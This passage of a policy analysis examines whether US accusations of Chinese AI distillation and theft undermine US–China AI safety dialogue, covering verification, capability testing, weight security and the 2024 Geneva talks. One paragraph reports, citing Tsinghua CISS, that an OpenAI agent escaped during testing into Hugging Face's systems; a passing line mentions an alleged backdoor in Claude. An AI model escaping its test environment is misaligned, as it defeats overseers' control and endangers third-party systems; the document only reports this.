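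It is hard to trace either case to the theft accusations. Sanders's critics accused him of helping Chinese propaganda, not theft. The delegation visited at about the time of the charge against Moonshot, but the commission reports to Congress on China's military and economic development, so Chinese companies had reason to avoid it anyway. The delegates did meet Chinese officials and think-tank experts. Travel had already become a concern before then. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid the United States for security reasons. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) finds that AI research worldwide is splitting into American and Chinese spheres, but this trend also began before the 2026 accusations.

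At least one Chinese group still travelled to the US after the September advisory. In October a delegation from Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed technical staff on China's approach to AI safety. Citing Politico, Maxwell (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* that the group also met technology companies in New York and Washington and attended an invitation-only conference in Berkeley. OpenAI received the delegation even though it had itself accused Chinese developers of distillation. But Concordia doesn't compete with OpenAI, so a visit by engineers from Moonshot or DeepSeek would be a harder test of whether dialogue can continue despite the accusations.

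The visit is also only weak evidence about leakage, because its known purpose was for Chinese visitors to brief Americans. According to Maxwell, the Americans particularly wanted to know whether China would slow the development of advanced AI if the United States did the same. People can discuss that without revealing anything about how a model works. Joint technical work is riskier. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists three dangers: cooperation could advance harmful capabilities, expose sensitive information about a strategic technology, or give a hostile participant an opening to do damage. Rivals would have these worries even without accusations of theft.

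Accusations of distillation may make American companies less willing to share their models' answers with Chinese researchers, even for safety work. When the worry is theft of model weights, engineers can still show Chinese colleagues how a model answers test questions, because the weights stay on the company's servers. Distillation uses the answers themselves, so a company worried about it wants to protect them too. Two labs comparing methods for detecting deception, for example, might need to exchange thousands of answers along with the model's reasoning, which is close to what the September advisory accuses Chinese firms of collecting. A company lawyer could reasonably object. None of the public cases shows that a lawyer has done so, but companies have little reason to announce meetings they cancelled.

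The accusations would add theft to the grievances on the agenda, which already include chip controls. Bessent, who threatened the sanctions, also agreed with Vice Premier He Lifeng in September to set up the AI dialogue, according to MacCarthy. Because he handles both, a quarrel over Moonshot could easily spread into a meeting about AI incidents. He can also hold back a sanction to keep the meeting going, which a delegation of scientists could not do.

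American accusations are only one of the problems. Xiao faults Beijing for calling for substantive technical talks without publicly setting out its own agenda or objectives, which leaves many of the proposed topics to the Americans. Grievances are more likely to dominate a meeting when one side proposes little else to discuss. If accusations harm dialogue, so did the Chinese allegation of a backdoor in Claude, an American company's product. Experts working unofficially have made more progress. Nine days after the advisory, US and Chinese security specialists were jointly proposing nuclear-style safeguards, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

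### Words and measures

Several of the most pessimistic forecasts focus more on penalties than on rhetoric. Triolo said the danger depends on the number of companies involved and the type of penalty. Xiao's most specific request is about the timing of sanctions. In late July, China's Ministry of Commerce told Washington to stop "smearing" Chinese companies, but it threatened countermeasures only for actions that cause "substantive harm". In the same statement, it asked for more dialogue on AI.

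Earlier damage to cooperation also came largely from government actions rather than rhetoric. The Wire China lists three: Western governments left Chinese institutions out of the international network of AI safety institutes, the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on the Entity List, and, according to some American experts, export controls made it harder to work with China on AI governance. Politer language wouldn't solve the practical problems that blacklisting creates for an institute's scientists.

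The best evidence that rhetoric alone does harm comes from Shanghai in July 2025. The White House had just published its AI Action Plan, which opens by saying that the United States is in a race "to achieve global dominance" in AI. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, attended a meeting during the World AI Conference and told Transformer that a Chinese participant there said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. That is plausible, because Chinese safety advocates have opponents at home who can quote the White House to argue that caution would mean losing. But this is one remark, and it was about the language of a race rather than accusations of theft. Talk of dominance gives China a reason to speed up, whereas China can respond to an accusation of theft by denying it or changing its behavior.

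Accusations of theft often appear alongside talk of an AI race, so the race talk may explain some of the harm that people attribute to the accusations. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race takes hold, even if it isn't racing now. The argument could extend to the accusations if Chinese leaders took them to mean that Washington would never accept a strong Chinese AI industry. The Fudan analysis comes close to this when it says that American controls may push Chinese developers to speed up their own innovation, but it again attributes the effect to the controls rather than to what officials say about them.

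The White House memo of April is fairly close to an accusation without a penalty, so it helps separate the effect of accusations from the effect of penalties. It proposed exploring ways to hold foreign distillers accountable but did not sanction anybody. The following month, Trump and Xi agreed to start the AI dialogue. The accusation alone therefore did not prevent an agreement to talk, although it may have made the talks less frank.

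The weakness of this test is that officials don't treat words and measures as separate. Bessent's phrase about crossing the line into theft works as a legal threshold, above which distillation is no longer just a commercial dispute and Washington may impose sanctions. Chinese officials who hear the word "theft" have good reason to expect a penalty. The Nvidia affair is similar. MacCarthy writes that it strengthened a bipartisan push for tighter controls. The proposed controls include measures in the Senate's defence bill on chip exports, chip tracking and chipmaking equipment, and a Commerce Department rule to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips in servers abroad. All this happened before anyone had publicly proved that a secret changed hands. But these proposals already had supporters, so the allegations probably did more to advance them than to create them.

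If penalties cause most of the damage, the US can publish its evidence and shut down fraudulent accounts with little harm to diplomacy, as long as it is careful with sanctions. If the accusations themselves also cause damage, the US would do better to raise true ones privately first, as Commerce Department officials did in Chengdu in July.

### The advocate's dilemma

People who want both strict security at American AI companies and an agreement with China face a harder choice than officials who want only one. Sacks describes an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." An advocate who talks about Chinese spies may win votes for rules on protecting model weights, but Chinese readers will see the same speeches. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), see a similar tension at Anthropic. They note that the company stresses safety at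 home while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promotes an arms race narrative abroad and calls export controls essential to winning.

The gain could be large. Secure weights are valuable, and Just Security also makes an economic case for acting against distillation, because labs that extract capabilities without paying for the computing, engineering and safety work undermine the companies that do pay. The harm could also be large if an agreement with China would have prevented a catastrophe that neither country could prevent alone.

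A simple inequality shows what has to be true for the cost to be greater. Let *g* be the amount by which the China argument raises the chance that the security rules pass, and *S* the harm those rules would prevent. Let *c* be the amount by which it lowers the chance of a working agreement with China, and *A* the harm that agreement would prevent. The argument does more harm than good if

*c* × *A* > *g* × *S*.

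If, hypothetically, the argument raised the chance of the rules by 20 percentage points and lowered the chance of an agreement by 5, the agreement would have to prevent more than four times as much harm as the rules for the loss to outweigh the gain.

*c* can be large only if an agreement had a real chance. The former negotiators in Kimmel's survey doubted that talks on most topics would even be productive. The advocate's own words must also make a difference in Beijing. Another think-tank paper about Chinese theft adds little once the Treasury Secretary has threatened sanctions. An accusation from a leading company can matter much more, as Anthropic's did once the White House took it up.

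The gain is also less certain than Sacks's remark suggests, because people often cite China to argue against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the claim that the way to beat China is to "outrace them in innovation" rather than burden developers with European-style rules. In 2024 California considered a bill, SB 1047, that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before release. According to Transformer, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Theft is a better argument for security than the race is, because developing AI faster doesn't prevent theft. But an advocate who persuades legislators that China is the main danger can't control what they conclude from it. The bills that the Fudan analysis attributes to the distillation charge limit what China can obtain, and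 by its account none of them requires American companies to guard their weights better.

Any benefit of using the China argument also depends on whether the rules need it to pass. Advocates who can win by pointing to criminals or other governments give up nothing by leaving China out. They face a dilemma only where legislators would vote for the rules solely because of China.

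## The case that security and cooperation can proceed together

People who want both strict security and an agreement with China face a dilemma only if accusations of Chinese theft make the agreement less likely. Some officials and researchers in both countries think the governments can argue about theft and manage shared dangers at the same time. A few also argue that better-protected models would make cooperation easier.

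### Arguing about theft and cooperating anyway

Compartmentalisation means cooperating on one issue despite disputes on others. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had threatened sanctions over distillation in July, made the case for it on 10 November 2026 in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said "we should harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But he presented the new government dialogue on AI as a way to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command.

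Bessent seems not to have brought up the theft dispute in the speech. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), a summary of the text the Treasury released, mentions neither theft nor distillation. The Straits Times noted that he also did not mention the Nvidia affair, which was less than two weeks old.

Chinese officials made a similar distinction. The foreign ministry had called the spying accusations in that affair "a smear". China's ambassador, Xie Feng, nevertheless told the same gala that cooperation "may not resolve every challenge" but that "none can be resolved without it", according to The Yeshiva World's *NO ILLUSIONS*. Xinhua's *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026) quoted Bessent on the friendship between the two presidents and reported the AI dialogue,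 but left out his warning about illusions. Such selective reporting can shield a dialogue from public anger in China, though Chinese officials can read the full speech.

Compartmentalisation can work without trust, as long as each government would rather be warned about a dangerous AI system than not. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment expects "self-interest" to drive each country's decisions on safety, according to a column in Jewish World Review. He adds that leaders who can't see what the other side is doing about safety will assume it is doing nothing. In China Daily, a commentator named Teng makes a similar case for cooperating only on shared risks, such as AI-enabled cybercrime and threats to critical infrastructure, and calls this "responsible self-protection".

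An incident described by Tsinghua CISS, the security centre where Xiao Qian is deputy director, shows how the dangers of AI can involve both countries despite the accusations. An OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain it. Z.ai is one of the six companies that the US agencies accused of distillation in September.

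Supporters of tougher measures against China can also support keeping security disputes separate from AI safety talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants tighter export controls but argues that even an escalation would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety". *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) quotes him in support of its own proposal for talks. His view and Bessent's speech show that some people in Washington want to keep the issues apart, but a speech at a gala is weak evidence that they can.

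### Whether better-protected models make cooperation safer

A government has little reason to show a rival anything if it expects the rival to copy it. If American companies were confident that nobody could steal their models' weights, they could host Chinese researchers or discuss safety methods with less fear that the contact was a cover for theft. The underlying problem, according to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), is that the United States may want to make a competitor's AI safer for its own protection, as it did with Soviet nuclear weapons, but has to avoid making that AI more capable.

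Stolen models can also reach third parties. The thief may store a copy on poorly defended servers, and an insider may sell it. A criminal group could then remove the safeguards and use the American model to attack a Chinese bank. China therefore gains something from good security at American companies, even when they adopt it mainly to keep China out.

Bessent has linked the talks to the American lead more directly. In May he said he did not think there would be AI discussions with China if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. If he is right, theft that narrows the lead also weakens the basis for talks. But he added that Washington would put in "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and then roll them out to the world. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the talks were meant to preserve American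 dominance.

The argument about third parties is weaker than it looks, because they can get open-weight models without stealing anything. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) gives examples from both countries, including DeepSeek-v4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Guarding a model's weights does little against distillation, and it keeps a capability from criminals only while no freely available model has it.

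No one in this debate gives an example of an AI company that improved its security and then shared more with a rival. Tighter security could instead reduce sharing, because staff who need permission for every foreign contact will probably have fewer of them.

Even if the argument is right, it supports security measures, not the espionage framing. Someone who thinks the accusations damage dialogue could accept it and still want officials to talk less about Chinese theft.

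### Keeping powerful models from non-state actors

Both governments have said they want to keep advanced AI from terrorists and criminals, who threaten both countries. MacCarthy and Schonander report that after the Trump–Xi meeting in Beijing in May, Bessent promised a protocol on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". An agency report carried by TechCentral, *US, China to coordinate on AI threats* (2026), describes the same plan.

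In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, members of the unofficial Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue describe what such cooperation might involve. Kyle Chan, on the American side, worries most about biological weapons, because AI could guide people without expert training through the steps of making one. He proposes common limits on how models respond to dangerous requests. Without them, he expects "safety arbitrage", in which attackers look for the least restrictive model in either country. He also wants the two governments to share information about people who have tried to misuse models, including examples of their prompts. An emergency line would help when an attacker makes an operation against one country appear to come from the other.

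Qi Haotian, on the Chinese side, broadly agrees and writes that preventing such attacks is "not a concession to geopolitical rivals". Qi recommends starting with small, separate projects, such as guardrails that each country adopts in parallel for chemical and biological questions. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings is less hopeful. Laboratories and computers are harder to monitor than nuclear programmes because they lack the same large physical footprint, and he doubts the measures will work unless the major powers act with a shared purpose.

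If both governments fear the same thieves, security can itself be a topic for talks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares this with the Nonproliferation Treaty, under which rival powers agreed to keep nuclear material from terrorists. It recommends that states secure AI chips, research and model weights, and build safeguards into the models. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Ben Bucknall of Oxford University and colleagues, suggests that the two countries could develop common standards for protecting weights while each company keeps its own defences secret. They could also study how an outside inspector might confirm that a company meets the standards without seeing the weights. Countries already write cryptographic standards together while keeping their own systems private. The main danger is that the discussions would expose weaknesses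 in existing defences.

Open-weight models are the hard part of this agenda. Almost all Chinese models are open, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, and a country that publishes most of its weights has fewer to protect. An American proposal to keep powerful models from non-state actors could easily sound like an attempt to stop Chinese companies from publishing. Qi supports safeguards against clearly defined dangerous uses but opposes broad limits on the spread of AI, partly because they would hold back poorer countries. The Wire China nevertheless calls open-weight models an unusually promising subject, provided neither side uses it to score points.

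The focus on non-state actors also leaves out the threat each government probably takes most seriously, the other government. This omission makes the subject easier to discuss, but it also means that an agreement on criminals and terrorists would leave the dispute over Chinese theft unresolved.

### What joint technical work gives away

Some forms of cooperation on AI safety give away much more than others. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which countries pursue the same goal separately, from collaboration, in which they work on it together. In their account, joint research could advance harmful capabilities in two ways. It could make AI more capable everywhere, because some safety techniques also improve a model's performance, or it could help the rival catch up even if it adds nothing to the most advanced models. Cooperation could also expose secrets outside AI. For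 instance, researchers may need to know where a power grid is weak to estimate what an AI-assisted cyberattack would do to it. A hostile participant could also hide a backdoor in shared software.

They assess four areas of technical work against these risks.

| Area | Could it improve a rival's AI? | Could it expose secrets? | Could a participant do harm? | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about AI systems or computing | Unlikely if the method only confirms a claim | Yes, especially if inspectors enter data centres | Yes, through a backdoor that makes a cheat look honest | More suitable |
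| Protocols: writing down agreed procedures | Very little, since both sides already know the content | Little, if the parties avoid sensitive topics | Not directly, though states may bend standards in their own favour | More suitable |
| Infrastructure: shared software or computing | Yes, since most tools have many uses | Yes, if it builds on national systems | Yes, through misuse or tampering | Harder |
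| Evaluations: testing what models can do | Yes, if the parties share ways to draw out a model's best performance | Yes, in fields such as cyberattack | Yes, if testers get access to models and systems | Harder |

These are reasoned judgements, not measurements, and Bucknall and colleagues did not try to compare the benefits of the four areas. They also don't advise rivals to avoid the harder two, and each of those includes some safer projects. For example, software for running tests reveals much less than the tests themselves.

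An example shows why verification comes out better than dangerous-capability testing. Suppose the two countries agree to announce any training run that uses more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the level at which an order by President Biden, since rescinded, required American developers to report. A company states that it stayed below the limit. An inspector can check this from three numbers, because a run can't use more operations than

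number of chips × top speed of each chip × running time.

With 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, a 30-day run (about 2.6 million seconds) can perform at most about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, so the company's statement is true. With 50,000 chips, the maximum would be 1.3 × 10²⁶, and the inspector would need more evidence.

The inspector learns how much computing power the company has and how long it ran, but does not need the model's weights, training data or answers. The method is not secret either, and knowing how to do this multiplication does not help anyone build a better model.

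The check could still reveal the building's security systems to an inspector, and it would miss any chips the company has somewhere else. Using agreed instruments that record only the necessary numbers would reduce the first problem, and spot checks on chip shipments would reduce the second. The two sides could also publish the design of the instruments and pay outsiders to find flaws, which would make a hidden backdoor less likely.

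Suppose the two countries agree to share a test of 100 hacking tasks to find out whether their models can break into computer networks. A model completes 15 of the tasks when the testers simply ask. After the testers write better instructions and add software tools, the same model completes 45. A serious safety test has to include these improvements, because real attackers will make them too.

If the testers share only the tasks, the rival learns which skills American experts consider dangerous and gets a score it can try to raise. If they also share the instructions and tools, the rival may be able to raise its own model's score from 15 tasks to 45. In a real example of such a transfer, described by Bucknall and colleagues, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers then built the instruction into their products.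 If the two sides run the test together on an American model, the Chinese testers also see its answers, which are the data used in distillation.

The verification method confirms what the company has already stated, whereas the capability test reveals something new and may show how to reproduce it. Accusations of distillation should therefore harm joint testing more than they harm verification. Accusations of chip smuggling could harm verification more, because a Chinese company with smuggled chips would not want an American inspector to count them.

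The exchange of "best practices" that Bessent described could belong to either category. Officials can discuss when a company should test a model, who should see the results and what should happen after a bad one without revealing anything useful to a rival developer. Exchanging the test tasks and techniques would be riskier. A shared definition of an AI incident, which Bucknall and colleagues recommend as a topic for joint protocols, is also low-risk. The new incident channel will need one, or the two governments may disagree about when to use it.

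### Where American and Chinese documents agree

Safe topics are of little use unless both countries care about them. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) examines 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, for common concerns. They include laws, technical standards, company white papers and papers announcing new models. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people. They read the documents in the original languages, sorted 430 passages by the risk or policy discussed, and rated the overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak.

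They found strong overlap on two risks: unreliable systems and users' lack of information about how AI reaches its results. They also found strong overlap on two approaches to governance: using AI to improve safety, and bringing companies, experts and officials together. There was moderate overlap on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, bias and model testing, and little on privacy, legal liability and formal risk assessments.

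The countries thus agree most on subjects that have little to do with catastrophe. Even where they discuss the same danger, they may treat it differently. For example, a Chinese state-linked think tank tested models for help with hazardous chemicals, but classed this as a content problem alongside gambling and pornography. The question in American documents was how much AI would add to what a would-be weapon-maker could already do. American officials also worried more about accidentally improving a rival country's cyber capabilities.

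Both sides worried about theft of model weights. American companies promised to protect their weights, and Biden's order required them to report how they did so. A Chinese industry report warned of model theft as early as 2021, and the technology company Tencent later described ways to stop leaks by its own staff. Chinese developers evidently see themselves as possible victims of theft too, so weight security is a more natural subject for talks than the American accusations suggest.

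Siddiqui and colleagues recommend different topics for different groups:

- **Governments** should discuss how to test for capabilities that threaten national security and how to keep advanced AI from non-state actors. They could also try to agree on red lines.
- **Standards bodies** should work on reliability and resistance to attack in commercial products, and leave national security aside.
- **Companies** should cooperate on labelling AI-generated content, perhaps by bringing Chinese firms into an existing American-led coalition.
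- **Track II participants** should take up newer ideas, such as registering powerful models or using AI to test other AI.

The researchers collected the documents in April 2024, so some findings are out of date. Executive-branch documents, notably Biden's order, supplied 161 of the 189 American passages. A Chinese draft safety standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft dropped the reference. The researchers checked one another's work but did not calculate how often they agreed independently. They warn that common ground doesn't show where dialogue would be most valuable. Similar published language on testing also doesn't mean that two governments will discuss their tests.

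### A proposal for modest talks

In July 2026, MacCarthy and Schonander turned this idea into a plan for the government dialogue. They wanted technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and share what they knew about a short list of risks, including cyberattacks, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and AI errors that could cause a disaster in critical infrastructure. The experts would compare ways to reduce these risks and to test for them before a model's release.

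In the talks, each side would decide on its own safety measures without trading them for concessions or making them conditional on the other's. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls this approach "AI safety in parallel". The model is the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, each country had its own reasons to keep people in control, and the diplomats negotiated only when and how to say so.

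Other experts wanted more from the talks. McGuire hoped for agreements that would place some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, the consultant who warned in July that retaliation could scuttle the dialogue, suggested a mechanism for managing crises, with red lines that would cover model theft as well as cyberattacks and biological weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander thought both ideas went beyond what the next phase of talks could achieve, and that red lines should wait until the two sides had built some confidence.

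They would also exclude several disputes from the talks. Export controls would stay on a separate track, Washington would not use the talks to press China to restrict its open-source models, and the Chinese side could not ask for access to the best American ones. Access was already a source of tension. In April, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown flaws in software, and it gave selected organisations access to the model so they could repair their systems. It included no Chinese institutions and refused a request from a Chinese think tank.

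The plan suits risks that each country would want to reduce even if the other did nothing. For example, the United States benefits from testing whether its own models could help someone make biological weapons, whatever China does. Parallel action works less well where safety means giving up an advantage. If a government would slow down its most advanced AI projects only if its rival did the same, it needs a verifiable agreement, which the proposal deliberately excludes. The verification methods that Bucknall and colleagues favour would matter much more in that case.

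### When the accuser is also the negotiator

The usual objection to compartmentalisation is that the two issues cannot be kept separate, since Bessent both threatens the sanctions and speaks for the dialogue. On 9 September, shortly before the talks in New York, Gonzalez (2026) reported in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* that Bessent had warned "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. A Chinese official who hears that warning may wonder whether a later proposal for joint safety standards is part of the race.

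Cooperation between the United States and China on climate policy depended heavily on support from the two countries' leaders, and shrank sharply when Trump withdrew his support in his first term, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. A safety dialogue that depends on Bessent and the two presidents could end the same way, whether or not the two countries quarrel over AI theft.

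One reply is that the double role also gives Bessent a reason to hold back, as he seems to have done in his November speech. But he has that reason only as long as he values the dialogue, and he doesn't control what intelligence agencies or Congress say about China.

A stronger reply is to let specialists and researchers outside government do the work. MacCarthy and Schonander want senior officials to attend so that the talks carry authority, and specialists to discuss the substance. Specialists can compare testing procedures without settling whether Moonshot copied Claude. Researchers outside government need even less political support. China Focus points out that foundations can fund their work and universities can host it, and argues that this is why the work has continued under Trump's second administration.

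Co-authorship figures partly support this. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the main source of foreign co-authors for Americans working on AI safety, and that it kept that position through the early American export controls on chips. But their complete figures stop before 2023, well before the theft accusations of 2026. University researchers also can't open a company's data centre to inspectors or decide what goes through the incident channel without the officials who make those accusations.

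## The case that other disputes decide whether talks succeed

The first government talks on AI achieved very little, even though they took place almost two years before American companies and officials accused Chinese developers of industrial-scale distillation. This supports the third view, that theft is a minor influence on whether talks succeed and that the main ones are the dispute over chips, whether each government has the right people to send, and what its leaders can accept at home.

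### The Geneva talks of May 2024

After months of preparation, Biden and Xi committed to official talks on AI at their summit near San Francisco in November 2023, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). A senior US official told reporters that the talks were "scoped to be focused on risk and safety" and that the Americans wanted to exchange views on technical risks, not reach a particular result (Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024)). An official quoted in CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* ruled out joint research and said that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation", so the Americans had excluded export controls before they arrived. They also planned to complain that China's rapid use of AI, including in its military, often undermined US and allied security.

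The delegations met on 14 May. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) shows that Yang also brought officials from the science, industry and economic planning ministries, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

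The governments issued separate summaries the next day, neither of which mentioned theft. The Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", without explaining what they meant. The Chinese summary, translated by Geopolitechs, recorded agreement that AI brings both opportunities and risks. It also called for the United Nations to lead global AI governance and took "a stern stance on the U.S. restrictions and pressure" in AI. Keaten and Chan (2024), in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*, note that Beijing had previously attacked the chip controls, and that Biden had also restricted American investment in Chinese AI.

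Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, blames mismatched expectations in Geneva, saying that the US sent technical experts while China sent foreign-policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted. This account is a little too simple, because four of the six Chinese bodies there dealt with science, industry, planning or the internet, although a science ministry can send a diplomat. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis from June 2026, describes technical expertise as "sorely lacking" in Geneva and blames generalists on both sides. The official summaries name only agencies and co-chairs, so they don't show who else attended. They do support Singer's main point about mismatched expectations, because each government stressed a different subject.

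The Asia Society counts the November 2024 nuclear statement as the only concrete US–China understanding on AI. The Geneva channel lapsed when Trump returned to office. In May 2026 the two countries agreed to start a new dialogue, which would end what *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* calls a two-year freeze.

### Chips for safety

If chips are the obstacle, the two governments could try a "chips for safety" bargain, in which the United States would ease export controls on advanced AI chips and China would commit to stronger safety measures. Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, supports such a bargain. According to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, he calls the controls "an act of aggression" and argues that Washington should be willing to compromise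 on them because they didn't prevent China from creating powerful AI.

Singer thinks Washington should reject the bargain, as it did in 2024, and considers a broader détente over AI neither realistic nor desirable. McGuire warns in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the United States would let China catch up, and would then have to hope that China kept the agreement and didn't use its stronger AI against American security. The exchange is also uneven, because chips would keep working for years after delivery even if a developer quietly dropped its promise to test its models.

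Anthropic argued in a May 2026 policy memo that if Chinese models catch up with American ones, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release products sooner and spend less time on safety, and both governments will hesitate to regulate. A bargain that gave China more American chips could then make AI more dangerous even if China kept its word. The argument depends on China needing those chips to catch up.

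People who follow the issue disagree about how much Beijing would concede to get American chips. MacCarthy says the Chinese authorities don't want to rely on chips that Washington could cut off, and would rather use weaker ones from Huawei for a time. McGuire says Chinese companies and leaders repeatedly describe export controls as the biggest constraint on their AI. Both can be right if companies want the best chips now while the government wants to stop needing them. In that case, Beijing would make some safety commitments in exchange for chips today, but fewer each year as Huawei improves. Washington has also given up some of its leverage by approving limited exports of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, in January 2026, though it had not agreed to sell more advanced designs.

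Singer, McGuire, and MacCarthy and Schonander all want safety talks that leave out export controls. The Americans wanted the same in Geneva, but the Chinese delegation complained about the controls anyway. Singer expects a better conversation now because China has begun to take extreme risks more seriously. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, has developed its own tests for them, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the results resembled his company's. Singer would start with how to test models, including how to organise "red teams" that try to make a model misbehave. Neither side would reveal the prompts it uses to extract sensitive data, or specialist knowledge in fields such as biology.

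### Who could carry out an agreement

The Asia Society argues that even willing leaders would struggle to get results because of an "expertise-authority gap". Power lies mostly with people who can't test frontier models, and no institution in either country combines technical testing, security authority and diplomacy.

| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | CAISI, a testing centre in the Commerce Department; the nuclear security agency, for nuclear risks | Research institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory |
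| Judging security threats | NSA and other cyber and intelligence agencies | Ministries of state security and public security; the military |
| Industrial policy | Commerce Department | Industry ministry and the economic planning commission |
| Negotiating | Treasury, which leads the trade talks; State Department | Foreign and commerce ministries |

CAISI has voluntary agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI, but it can't block a release. It also lacks political protection. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations. The NSA has far more influence, but an intelligence agency is an awkward partner for early talks with China. Bessent has the president's backing but a small staff.

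China's closest equivalent to CAISI, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of research institutions, several of which test models. The foreign ministry represents China abroad, but it lacks technical staff and does not have the rank to direct the security services or the planners. One well-qualified member of the association, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the US Entity List, so its presence at the talks would be awkward.

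If the two leaders agreed that each country would warn the other when a model could help make a biological weapon, someone would have to write a test, get access to an unreleased model, run the test and decide whether to tell a foreign government the result. CAISI could run the test if the company agreed, but other agencies would have to approve the warning. A Shanghai laboratory could run a similar test, but would then depend on security officials who might never have attended the talks.

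The Asia Society calls distrust and competition "fundamental" and doesn't claim that bureaucracy matters more. Its argument about bureaucracy is better at explaining why promises lapse than why governments refuse to make them. The nuclear statement fits this argument well, because the two presidents could make it without a test or a new agency.

### What leaders can accept at home

Trump supports talks with China on AI but opposes rules that might slow American companies. On 19 November 2026, in Shenzhen, he said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). According to the Chinese foreign ministry, he also called for cooperation on "super intelligence". Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, had pointed to the same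 contrast in September. The day before, a former Trump administration official had told Politico that "there isn't a deal to be had on AI" and that there might never be one (quoted in Goddard, *Don't Expect an AI Deal from Trump-Xi Summit*, 2026).

These positions are consistent, because talking to China imposes nothing on American companies. But they limit what Washington can offer, since it can't promise China that American companies will run tests it won't require at home. Trump's executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before release. According to the Asia Society, some people see even a voluntary review like this as the start of a licensing system.

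China has not said publicly what it wants from the talks, as Xiao Qian complained. Judging by the Asia Society's description of the Chinese government, one reason may be that many agencies have a claim to AI policy but none is in charge of it. Beijing also prefers to work through the United Nations and bodies it leads, such as its proposed World AI Cooperation Organization. A detailed agenda for talks with Washington alone would fit poorly with that preference.

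### Pressure as leverage

McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, draws a harder lesson from Geneva than Singer does. He thinks China treats safety talks as a way to get technology it needs, and would not accept serious limits today or keep to them if it did. He still wants an eventual agreement with real constraints.

McGuire estimates that China is about eight months behind and says it worries more about falling further behind than about terrorists using dangerous models. He adds that Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. Some believe that Soviet concessions in arms talks contributed to the Soviet Union's decline.

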